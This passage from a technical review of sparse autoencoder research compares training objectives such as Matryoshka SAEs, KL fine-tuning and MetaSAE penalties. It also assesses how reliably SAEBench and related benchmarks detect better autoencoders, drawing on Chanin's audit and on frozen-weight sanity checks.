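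Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic clusters of points. ReLU and JumpReLU latents had low F1 on a cluster that no flat boundary could separate from the rest. TopK SAEs had high reconstruction error on clusters with more dimensions than k. Their own design, SpaDE, measures the distance from the activation to a set of learned points, so a latent can fire in a limited region and the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE had high F1 on both kinds of cluster. Hindupur and colleagues report similar limitations of the older designs in a small language model trained on formal languages and in the image model DINOv2.

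If a concept has a shape that a ReLU or TopK encoder can't isolate with a single latent, one-latent sparse probing scores should fall the most, since several latents together can often outline the concept's region. The synthetic F1 results show this effect for individual latents. For SAEBench, the effect is an assumption, because nobody knows how many of the benchmark's concepts have such a shape. For any that do, a new loss on the same encoder could improve reconstruction but could not produce a single latent that detects the concept.

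## Which objectives have raised benchmark scores?

The clearest gains have come from Matryoshka SAEs, whose loss rewards keeping general latents intact. Losses that train the SAE to match the language model's output raise some scores and lower others. Several penalties from 2026 have also raised scores, but most of these improvements were measured on only one or two external tests and very few training runs.

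### Matryoshka SAEs

A standard SAE treats all its latents alike. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) put the latents in a fixed order and require the first few to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

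where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents only, and the last term is the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents. The main experiments use five prefixes, with 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. A latent in the first group affects all five reconstruction errors, while one in the last group affects only the error of the full SAE.

The "starts with S" example from the previous section shows why this discourages absorption. Every S-word adds the direction p to the activation, and "short", which makes up 20% of S-words, also adds c. Suppose the first prefix contains only the S latent. With separate latents, this prefix reconstructs every S-word except "short", where it misses c and has an error of 1, so its mean error is 0.2. With the merged solution, the S latent doesn't fire on "short", so the prefix misses both p and c. The error there is 2, and the mean is 0.4.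 The full SAE reconstructs everything exactly in both cases, so the solution with separate latents now has the lower total error.

Absorption still reduces the number of active latents, so the incentive to absorb reverses only if the loss doesn't penalize active latents too heavily. With an L0 penalty of weight λ, the loss is 0.2 + 1.2λ for the separate latents and 0.4 + λ for the merged version, so the separate latents have the lower loss if λ is below 1. The same trade-off applies to a BatchTopK SAE, although it has no λ.

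The nested loss also has a small bias of its own. Tilting the S latent's direction about 7° from p towards c lowers the sum of the two errors from 0.2, its value for the correct directions, to 0.175. The tilted latent is slightly wrong on most S-words but captures part of "short" when it is the only latent used in the reconstruction.

Bussmann and colleagues first trained both kinds of SAE on synthetic features arranged in a tree, where a child feature appears only with its parent. The standard SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE's parent latents kept firing and its decoder directions matched the true features with only small overlaps. They found the same difference in a small model trained on children's stories, where a standard SAE's latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" once another latent had specialised in that name. A Matryoshka SAE kept a complete latent for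 female names alongside its latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

#### Results on SAEBench

For the main test, Bussmann and colleagues trained five Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with L0 from 20 to 320. They used the same data order and hyperparameters as for the SAEs already in SAEBench. At an L0 of 40, they compare with the plain BatchTopK SAE, the natural control, as follows:

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
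|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |

The slightly worse reconstruction is expected, because the nested loss removes one way the BatchTopK SAE saves latents. At higher L0, the language model's prediction loss is about the same with either SAE's output. Training with the nested loss takes about 50% longer.

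Besides reducing absorption, Matryoshka SAEs scored higher than all six other designs on SCR and TPP. On sparse probing with one latent, they beat BatchTopK at every L0 and had the best scores of any design at low L0. Their autointerp scores were about the same as BatchTopK's. Karvonen and colleagues also found the Matryoshka SAE best on RAVEL. Its lead is clearest at an L0 between 40 and 200 and often disappears above 200.

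The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs grows with width, since their SCR scores generally improve as they widen, while those of most other designs fall. This fits the proposed mechanism, because widening an SAE adds specific latents that could activate in place of a general one, and the nested loss prevents this.

Bussmann and colleagues also varied the strength of the nested loss. One version weighted each error by the number of latents that its prefix adds. With prefixes of 25%, 50% and 100% of the latents, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 instead of a third each, so the full reconstruction counts for more. After 200 million training tokens, this version damaged the language model's predictions no more than BatchTopK did, but it was worse than the standard Matryoshka SAE on absorption and SCR. Using three prefixes instead of five had a similar effect. Using ten reduced absorption slightly further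 but made loss recovered and autointerp scores much worse. The benefits shrink as the loss becomes more like the ordinary one, so the nested loss very likely causes them.

Bussmann and colleagues trained one SAE per setting and report no repeated seeds. This matters less than it did for the single pair of Pythia SAEs in the decoder-preserving experiment, because the advantage is large and recurs at several sparsities. They chose fixed prefixes over randomly sampled ones partly because fixed prefixes scored slightly better on the same evaluations, so benchmark scores had a small influence on the design.

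#### Limits of the advantage

Matryoshka SAEs don't outperform other designs on every model. Karvonen and colleagues found no SCR advantage on Pythia-160M, which they attribute to the small model's weaker representation of concepts such as professions. Bussmann and colleagues also tested them on models trained only on board games, where the state of the board supplies known concepts. Matryoshka SAEs matched those concepts about as well as other designs did up to an L0 of about 150, and somewhat worse above that, possibly because the chess model's activations have only 512 entries.

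Synthetic data provide some independent support, since Matryoshka SAEs also matched the true features best in *SynthSAEBench*. But two thirds of the features in that test belong to trees, the structure that the nested loss was designed for.

Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) point out in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that the nested Matryoshka loss keeps early latents general but doesn't ensure that the same ones reappear across training runs or sparsity levels.

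### Matching the language model's output

Squared error weights errors equally in every direction, but errors in some directions may affect a language model's output strongly and others hardly at all. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that an SAE's errors change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. An SAE with low squared error can therefore still damage the model's behaviour, which is a reason to include that behaviour in the loss.

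In end-to-end training, the SAE learns to reduce the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities the language model produces with the original activation and those it produces with the SAE's output in its place. This takes a lot of compute because every training step needs two forward passes and a backward pass through the language model.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, tried a cheaper version. He trained SAEs on squared error as usual and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens:

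$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{squared error}}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The weight α changes with every batch so that the two terms have the same size. If the squared error is 5 and the KL divergence is 0.05, α is 100 and the total is still 5. A sparsity penalty that worked before fine-tuning therefore keeps its relative strength.

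Fine-tuning removed 20% to 50% of the increase in prediction loss that the SAEs caused. Karvonen got more than half of this benefit with only a rank-2 update, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to two directions. So an SAE's effect on the model can improve a great deal with little change to what its latents represent.

The benchmark results were mixed. Karvonen fine-tuned SAEs from the SAEBench suite for 15 million tokens, and separately compared end-to-end training from the start with training on squared error:

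| Change in training | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|
| KL fine-tuning of ReLU SAEs | sparse probing, RAVEL | SCR, TPP |
| KL fine-tuning of TopK SAEs | SCR, TPP | RAVEL, unlearning |
| End-to-end training of TopK SAEs | none consistently | RAVEL, absorption, SCR, TPP |

The changes were larger for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs, where they were small and inconsistent. Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs had more to gain because they start with worse reconstruction and suffer from shrinkage. The rise in their RAVEL scores could come directly from better reconstruction. Sparse probing doesn't use the decoder, so fine-tuning must also have improved the ReLU encoder. But improving an SAE's effect on the model's predictions doesn't guarantee a higher RAVEL score, because TopK SAEs' RAVEL scores fell despite that improvement.

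The end-to-end SAEs had an effect on prediction loss similar to that of the fine-tuned SAEs, but they did notably worse on four evaluations. Karvonen thinks the order of the training data may have hurt their scores. Researchers normally shuffle activations from many texts, but end-to-end training has to process whole passages, so each batch contains closely related tokens.

Two details make that explanation less convincing. He also trained the squared-error SAEs in this comparison on unshuffled passages, so the lack of shuffling can explain the gap only if it does more harm under the KL loss. And when he fine-tuned TopK SAEs with batches of 2 and 32 passages, he found only minor differences on SAEBench, although the fine-tuning was short and the result may not hold for a full training run.

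Alternatively, end-to-end SAEs may learn latents that are closer to what the model uses but harder for people to label. Karvonen raises this possibility, and the benchmark scores can't rule it out. The KL term, like the decoder-preserving loss, depends only on the SAE's output, so there was no strong reason to expect it to raise sparse probing scores. Karvonen reports no repeated seeds, so the smaller TopK changes are especially uncertain.

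### Penalising latents that blend concepts

An SAE can use fewer active latents by storing a combination of concepts in one latent. Researchers often detect this by training a second, much smaller SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. In earlier work, a meta-SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts for "scientist", "German" and "famous person". Bussmann and colleagues used meta-SAEs to measure this effect and found that they explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK decoder directions but only 42% in those of Matryoshka SAEs.

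Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, turns the measurement into a training penalty. The two SAEs train in alternation. The meta-SAE learns to reconstruct the main SAE's decoder directions, and the main SAE pays a penalty for each direction that the meta-SAE can reconstruct well:

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|w_i-\hat{w}_i\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here w_i is the decoder direction of latent i, ŵ_i is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, and σ² controls how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction error grows. With σ² = 1, a meta-SAE reconstruction error of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.90, and an error of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.41. The loss adds the average penalty, multiplied by a coefficient, to the usual reconstruction error.

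Levinson trained BatchTopK SAEs with 20,480 latents and an L0 of 64 on GPT-2 large. He tried nine combinations of the two settings and chose one mainly by how much it reduced co-occurrence, the tendency of pairs of latents to fire together more or less often than chance. The chosen SAE had 7.5% less co-occurrence than the ordinary SAE, but its reconstruction error was 9.3% higher.

Neither the loss nor the choice of settings used the external score, which Levinson calls fuzzing. A judge model reads a description of a latent and has to pick the real passage from a pair. In the other passage, random words replace those that activated the latent most. The score runs from −1 for always wrong to 1 for always right, with 0 for guessing. The penalty raised the score from 0.230 to 0.248, a relative gain of 7.6%. The share of correct answers rose from 61.5% to 62.4%.

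Levinson's statistical test gives a tiny p-value for this gain, but it treats about 20,000 matched pairs of latents as separate observations. The pairs all come from one SAE trained with the penalty and one trained without it, so the test doesn't measure how much the average would vary between training runs. As a control, he also trained the two SAEs together with the penalty set to zero and found no systematic effect.

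Variation between runs is a concern. The baseline SAE had a co-occurrence of 0.00227, while four other ordinary SAEs averaged 0.00215. Compared with that average, the penalty reduced co-occurrence by only about 2%. If the baseline's co-occurrence was unusual, its fuzzing score may have been too, and fuzzing scores for the other four SAEs would help settle this.

The examples of successful splitting don't explain the gain either. The ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", with a fuzzing score of 0.727. With the penalty, there was one latent for "too" meaning excess and another for "too" meaning "also". This split seems cleaner, but the scores were 0.681 and 0.174, both lower than before. Splitting "let" into three uses raised the score slightly for one and lowered it for the other two. The average gain must come largely from other latents, and it isn't clear that blending was what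 had lowered their scores.

Levinson repeated the test on Gemma-2-9B, where the same settings raised the fuzzing score by 8.6%. None of the other five combinations gave a clear gain. He describes the result as only directional because the SAEs had not finished training.

### Sparsity penalties for TopK SAEs

TopK SAEs dropped the L1 penalty because it shrinks latent values. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) brings sparsity penalties back in a form that avoids most of that shrinkage. Each input to its SAEs is the vector that a vision model produces for a whole image.

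Before the TopK step, many latents have positive values that the SAE then discards. The ordinary loss gives these discarded values no reason to be small. Let a be the latent values before selection, z the values after it, and μ a mask that includes only latents selected for at least one image in the batch. Jacquier and colleagues test two penalties, each averaged over the images in a batch:

$$R_1 = \|\mu \odot (a-z)\|_1, \qquad R_2 = \frac{\|\mu \odot a\|_1}{\|\mu \odot a\|_2}$$

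where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The off-support penalty R₁ pushes the discarded values towards zero and leaves the selected ones alone. The ratio penalty R₂ favours a few large values over many similar ones. It equals 2 for the values (1, 1, 1, 1) and 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0), and doubling every value leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't cause shrinkage by rewarding smaller latents. Without the mask, both penalties killed many latents. In one setting with R₁, the number of dead latents rose from 25 to 933.

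Jacquier and colleagues ran more thorough experiments than most in this area. They used three vision models, two image datasets and three values of k, and trained every SAE with three seeds. The SAEs with and without a penalty otherwise had the same settings.

Their main score, monosemanticity, measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. It is only partly external, because they chose the strength of each penalty to maximise it on validation data while keeping reconstruction as good as before, and they measured similarity with the same vision model that supplied the SAE's inputs. An improvement on the test images shows that the tuning carried over to new images, but it is weak evidence that the latents are better in any other way.

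Class purity is a better test because it uses human labels that played no part in training or tuning. For each latent, it finds the most common class among the ImageNet photographs that activate it, and reports that class's share. With k = 32, the averages were:

| Vision model | No penalty | Off-support penalty | Ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.220 | 0.278 | 0.232 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.285 | 0.310 | 0.286 |
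| Supervised ViT | 0.244 | 0.384 | 0.310 |

The off-support penalty raised purity in all nine combinations of model and k, although the gains were smaller at k = 128. Standard deviations between seeds were below 0.004, far smaller than the gains, so chance variation in training can't explain them. However, a latent that fires on only one photograph has a purity of 1 by definition, so average purity could have risen partly because more latents fire rarely, even if the others are no purer.

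The ratio penalty improved results in a second labelled test. Jacquier and colleagues kept only the few largest latents for each image and trained a probe to identify the image's class. With the ratio penalty, the probe needed fewer latents per image to reach the same accuracy in all nine combinations. The off-support penalty made no difference. The probe could still use any of the 8,192 latents, because the ones kept varied from image to image. The result shows that the SAE describes each image with fewer latents, whereas SAEBench's sparse probing tests whether one latent can detect a concept across all inputs. No one has yet run such a test of either penalty on a language model.

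### Weight regularisation

Weight regularisation is a standard technique in machine learning that penalises large weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, apply it to SAEs by adding this term to the loss:

$$\lambda_w\left(\|W_E\|_2^2 + \|W_D\|_2^2\right)$$

The penalty is the sum of the squared encoder and decoder weights, multiplied by a coefficient. The language-model SAEs keep every decoder direction at length one, so the decoder's part of the sum is constant and the penalty affects only the encoder.

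On Pythia-70M, the penalty made TopK SAEs more reproducible. The share of surviving latents that met a strict matching test across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But roughly 90% of the latents collapsed, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in the SAE used for the later tests.

Jedryszek and Crook then tested steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the activations as the model generates text. They sampled 300 live latents from each of two SAEs, tried each on three prompts, and used a language model to judge whether the text had moved towards the latent's described concept. The success rate rose from 6.3% (57 of 900 attempts) to 13.0% (72 of 555).

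The second figure covers fewer attempts because 115 of the 300 latents from the regularised SAE had no valid description, and so no concept to test them against. If those latents count as failures, the rate is 72 out of 900, or 8.0%, and the gap of 15 successes is small enough to be chance. Leaving them out makes sense for someone who picks latents by their descriptions, since they would never steer with an undescribed one, but not for someone asking whether the SAE as a whole has better latents. Average autointerp scores, which also cover only latents with valid descriptions, hardly changed.

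The SAEBench evidence is weaker still. Jedryszek and Crook note that regularised SAEs are often among the configurations that no other configuration beats on every score. But five of the six penalty strengths they tried were above zero, so regularised SAEs would make up most of that group even if the penalty had no effect.

It is also unclear whether the penalty does more than shrink the SAE. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of its benefit comes from finding a suitable number of latents, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents might learn similar ones. They leave that comparison to future work. It matters because narrower SAEs of most designs already have less absorption and better SCR scores in the SAEBench results.

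### Gains on the fault an objective targets

These experiments differ in how independent their tests are of the objective and the choice of settings:

| Objective | Measure that guided the settings | Most independent tests | Result on those tests | Training runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | SAEBench, for the type of prefix | sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL | higher at usual L0 | one, at several L0 |
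| KL fine-tuning | prediction loss | SAEBench | mixed | no repeats reported |
| MetaSAE penalty | co-occurrence | fuzzing | 0.018 higher | one |
| Off-support penalty | monosemanticity | class purity | higher in all nine combinations | three |
| Weight regularisation | latents shared between seeds | steering | higher only among described latents | one for steering |

Most of the successful objectives target a known fault that their benchmarks measure. Matryoshka SAEs target absorption, which SAEBench measures. The off-support penalty makes latents more selective, which class purity measures. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) describes another example, training with masking, which reduced absorption and raised sparse probing scores at every sparsity tested, while SCR scores were similar or better. Masking also improved probing on data unlike the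 training data, though probes on the raw activations still did better.

Some of these gains are weaker external evidence because the objective targets the same fault that the benchmark measures. The Matryoshka loss contains no information about first letters, so it doesn't directly optimise the absorption score. But it was designed to prevent absorption, so the drop in that score from 0.49 to 0.05 mainly shows that it met its aim. Similarly, Chanin left absorption out of his audit of SAEBench because it diagnoses one specific fault rather than general quality.

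The gains on SCR, TPP, RAVEL and sparse probing are stronger evidence of transfer, even if reduced absorption causes them. Suppose an SAE has a latent for female words, but separate latents fire in its place on "Lily" and many other names. Zeroing the general latent then removes only part of the gender information, which lowers the SCR score. If the nested loss repairs the general latent and the score rises, the objective has improved something it does not measure, which is transfer by the definition used here. Knowing how the improvement happens makes the transfer more believable.

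The shared mechanism limits how far the result extends. SAEBench's labelled concepts are mostly broad, such as gender, professions, languages and first letters. These are the concepts that absorption damages and that the early prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE protect. The nested loss does not protect a narrow concept with no more specific cases beneath it, so a benchmark made of narrow concepts might show a much smaller advantage. The lack of any gain on board-game models is consistent with this, but their small size could also explain it.

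Much of the measured advantage of Matryoshka SAEs comes from SCR and TPP, whose reliability for ranking SAEs is in doubt. Sparse probing is less directly related to the problem that Matryoshka SAEs were built to fix, and they beat BatchTopK on it at every sparsity. The margin is modest, but only because sparse probing scores differ little between any of the designs in SAEBench.

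## Can the benchmarks detect a better sparse autoencoder?

The benchmarks can detect large differences between SAEs, but most of them miss the small differences between training objectives. Two of them, SCR and TPP, sometimes give the worse SAE a higher score. An unchanged score may therefore mean that the objective had no effect, or that the benchmark is too insensitive to detect it.

The most thorough evidence comes from a May 2026 audit by Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench. He tested both forms of sparse probing, autointerp, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. He measured how much each score varies for the same SAE, how well it separates different SAEs and, where possible, how well it agrees with the true features of synthetic data. He left out the absorption metric and the unlearning benchmark, which needs chat models.

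### Scoring the same SAE again

Most of these evaluations contain random steps, such as sampling latents or training a probe, so one SAE gets a slightly different score each time. Chanin scored a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents five times, changing only the random seed. He then calculated how far apart two SAEs must be, with one scoring each, before this noise becomes an unlikely explanation at the 95% level. If a score has standard deviation s, the difference between two scores has standard deviation √2 s. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so the multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96:

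$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For sparse probing with one latent, s is 0.009, which gives a threshold of 0.035.

| Evaluation | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
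| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents zeroed | 0.345 | 0.039 |

With one latent, sae-probes can detect differences about nine times smaller than the original sparse probing benchmark can. Chanin attributes this to sae-probes' larger collection of datasets and its cross-validated probes. TPP with 50 zeroed latents is nearly useless for a single comparison because its detection threshold is almost as large as the score. RAVEL's two halves, cause and isolation, each vary by almost 0.02 between runs, but when one rises the other falls, so their average hardly changes.

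Many published score gaps are smaller than these thresholds. *AbsTopK* reports SAEBench scores in which TopK and JumpReLU SAEs differ by 0.02 on both sparse probing and SCR. If those scores used the usual settings, rescoring noise could explain both gaps. The Matryoshka SAE's lead of 30% or more on SCR is too large for that noise to explain, since it would be at least 0.06 on a score of 0.2.

The thresholds are rules of thumb, because the noise typically varied by up to a factor of two when Chanin repeated the measurement on three other SAEs, from three model families in all. They also apply only when both SAEs go through an identical evaluation. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the evaluation pipeline for autointerp scores on two language models and found that pipeline choices dominate the variance, so an autointerp score from one paper is a poor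 baseline for another.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

A benchmark that scores one SAE consistently may still fail to distinguish two SAEs. Chanin first tried an easy case with four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B: BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each with 50 or 100 active latents. He scored them repeatedly over 1.5 billion training tokens and divided the spread between SAEs by the jitter between checkpoints of the same SAE. At a ratio of 1, the SAEs differ by no more than the jitter.

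The ratio was 14.2 for squared error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 4.2 for one-latent sparse probing, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for autointerp. The comparison favors squared error, because an SAE with 100 active latents should reconstruct better than a similar one with 50. But the low ratios for RAVEL and autointerp are still concerning because these SAEs differ so much.

The harder case is closer to what researchers usually compare. It uses the four Matryoshka variants with three seeds each, mentioned earlier, which differ only in whether the nested loss samples one, two, three or four prefixes at each step. Chanin scored nine checkpoints per run and divided each metric's variance into a part due to the variant, a part due to the seed and a part due to the checkpoint:

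| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Autointerp | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. With the real scores, it exceeded 20% for only seven of the 34 metrics. Four were core measures that Chanin groups under reconstruction: squared error, explained variance, cosine similarity and the share of live latents. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL.

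RAVEL may not belong on this list. The simulation treated all scores as independent, but checkpoints from the same run share a seed, and the seed affected RAVEL scores as much as the variant did. RAVEL's rankings of the four variants also barely agreed between seeds, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.67 for one-latent sae-probes and 1.0 for squared error.

For one-latent sparse probing, the training seed accounted for 14 times as much variance as the variant. A researcher who trains one SAE per objective and compares them on this score is mostly comparing seeds. On nine of the 34 metrics (26%), the best variant differed for each seed, but choosing the best variant at random would produce this result 38% of the time.

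Chanin concludes that SAEBench isn't sensitive enough to guide most choices of training settings. But the variants may instead have been equally good. One prefix had the lowest reconstruction error for every seed, but lower error doesn't guarantee better latents. The experiment has no independent measure of quality, so we can't tell whether the metric is insensitive or the variants really tied. One small sign that the metrics measure different things is that two prefixes outscored the others on sae-probes with five latents for every seed.

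The runs were also short, at 300 million tokens, and used three seeds, the minimum for estimating variation between seeds. Both experiments used one layer of one language model.

### Agreement with known features

Synthetic data can supply the missing measure of quality. Chanin used SynthSAEBench, which he co-developed and in which every feature is a known direction. He trained 35 SAEs (five designs at seven values of L0) and built synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. In a typical probing task, the probe predicts whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether features 17 and 1,098 are both active. Autointerp needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so neither has been tested this way.

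The ground truth is again MCC, which measures how closely the latents' directions match the true features. The table gives the rank correlation between each benchmark and MCC. A value of 1 means that the benchmark ranks the SAEs in the same order as MCC, 0 means that the two rankings are uncorrelated, and −1 means that the benchmark reverses the order. The settings are 1, 4 and 16 latents for sparse probing, and 10, 100 and 500 zeroed latents for the other benchmarks.

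| Synthetic evaluation | Low setting | Middle setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing does well, but it saturates. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single common features, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An objective could therefore raise an SAE's MCC from 0.56 to 0.79 without visibly changing its probing score. Real concepts are harder to detect than these features, so saturation may matter less on language models.

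Sparse probing also barely penalises a latent for firing faintly on the wrong inputs, because the probe learns its own threshold for each latent. The F1 score does penalise such firing, and with 16 latents its correlation with single-feature probing was −0.22. An objective that made latents more precise could therefore improve the autoencoder without changing its sparse probing score.

### The case against SCR and TPP

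SCR's correlation with true SAE quality turns negative as the number of zeroed latents grows. With 50 zeroed latents it is already −0.31, so better SAEs tend to score lower. Chanin also built a perfect SAE, whose latents are the true features. When SCR zeroed 10 latents, this SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

He doesn't establish the cause, but the fixed number of zeroed latents probably contributes. Suppose a clean SAE stores gender in one latent. Zeroing 500 latents removes gender along with 499 other things, some of which the profession classifier may need. An SAE that spreads gender over hundreds of latents loses less other information, so zeroing many latents favors it.

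TPP scores have almost no correlation with the ground truth when 10 latents are zeroed. The correlation rises when more are zeroed, but it is always higher for rare features than for common ones. The synthetic SAEs have fewer latents than there are features, so Chanin assumes that they learn mainly the common features and uses the rare ones as a negative control. A benchmark of SAE quality shouldn't work best on features that the SAE has no latent for.

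On Gemma-2-2B, both TPP and SCR scores can fall as training proceeds. TPP with 50 or more zeroed latents declined in all four dissimilar SAEs. SCR with 10 zeroed latents declined in the two BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, but not in the Matryoshka SAEs.

Chanin treats any decline during training as a fault in the metric, but this is less certain for SCR than he suggests. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs with less training often had less absorption, and absorption should lower SCR scores. The BatchTopK SAEs may therefore really have become worse at isolating broad concepts with further training, while the nested loss may have protected the Matryoshka SAEs. The synthetic results don't depend on how training affects quality, so they are the stronger part of his case.

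Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR. The evidence supports him on TPP, and on SCR with 50 or more zeroed latents. It is less clear for SCR with few zeroed latents. SAEBench's main results use 20, and SCR scores correlated positively with MCC up to that number on the standard synthetic data. On altered versions of the data, the correlation with 10 zeroed latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, but each version had only five trained SAEs, too few for a stable rank correlation. The Matryoshka SAE's large lead on SCR is therefore weak evidence that its latents are better, and a small lead on SCR would not show that an SAE's latents are better.

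Dropping SCR and TPP leaves RAVEL as the only one of the six benchmarks that tests the decoder, and SAEBench has RAVEL data only for Gemma-2-2B. Both SCR and TPP can detect a ruined decoder. In Chanin's shuffled-decoder experiment, SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004.

### SAEs with frozen random weights

Chanin's audit mostly compares trained SAEs with one another. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether the benchmarks can distinguish a trained SAE from one whose weights are partly random.

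#### Recovering synthetic features

The experiments began with synthetic activations that had 100 entries each. Each activation was the sum of about 20 of 3,200 random feature directions. The features fired independently, which removed the correlations that cause absorption. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data.

When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. The BatchTopK SAE matched three of them with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

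Korznikov and colleagues then varied the features' frequencies widely, as in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

TopK's success shows that the features were recoverable, at least when all were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its hard limit on the number of active latents for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions. The test is severe, though, because with this many random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.33 with its closest neighbour, compared with about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench.

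They also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench. At an L0 of 20, the average best-match similarity between features and latents was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka, the lowest of the four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka SAEs the best on the same data. The reversal is striking, even though their comparison left out TopK and used other training settings and a slightly different measure. Known features can be used to check an SAE, but they don't give a ranking of designs that holds across training settings.

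#### Matching trained SAEs on real activations

For the main experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained standard SAEs and three restricted versions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The frozen-decoder version keeps the decoder directions at their random starting values and trains the rest of the SAE. The soft-frozen version lets each decoder direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or above. The frozen-encoder version fixes the encoder directions, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.

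The restricted SAEs came close to the trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on autointerp, 0.69 against 0.72 on one-latent sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. Those figures take the best restricted version for each test, and no single version achieved all three. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Sparse probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
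|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE matches the trained one on RAVEL but falls well behind on sparse probing. The frozen-decoder SAE does the opposite. The soft-frozen SAE got the high autointerp score, while only about 30% of the frozen-encoder SAE's latents scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

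Over three seeds, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The remaining comparisons don't show that the SAEs perform equally well. In the table, the trained SAE scores 0.029 higher than the frozen-decoder SAE on one-latent probing, but the three seeds vary so much that the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.02 to 0.08.

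Some of the near-matches on RAVEL are weak evidence about SAEs. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave the other attributes intact. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every SAE, including the trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.52. On Llama, one restricted SAE scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE, even though it explained none of the variance and its probes did no better than guessing. RAVEL had a useful range only at layer 12.

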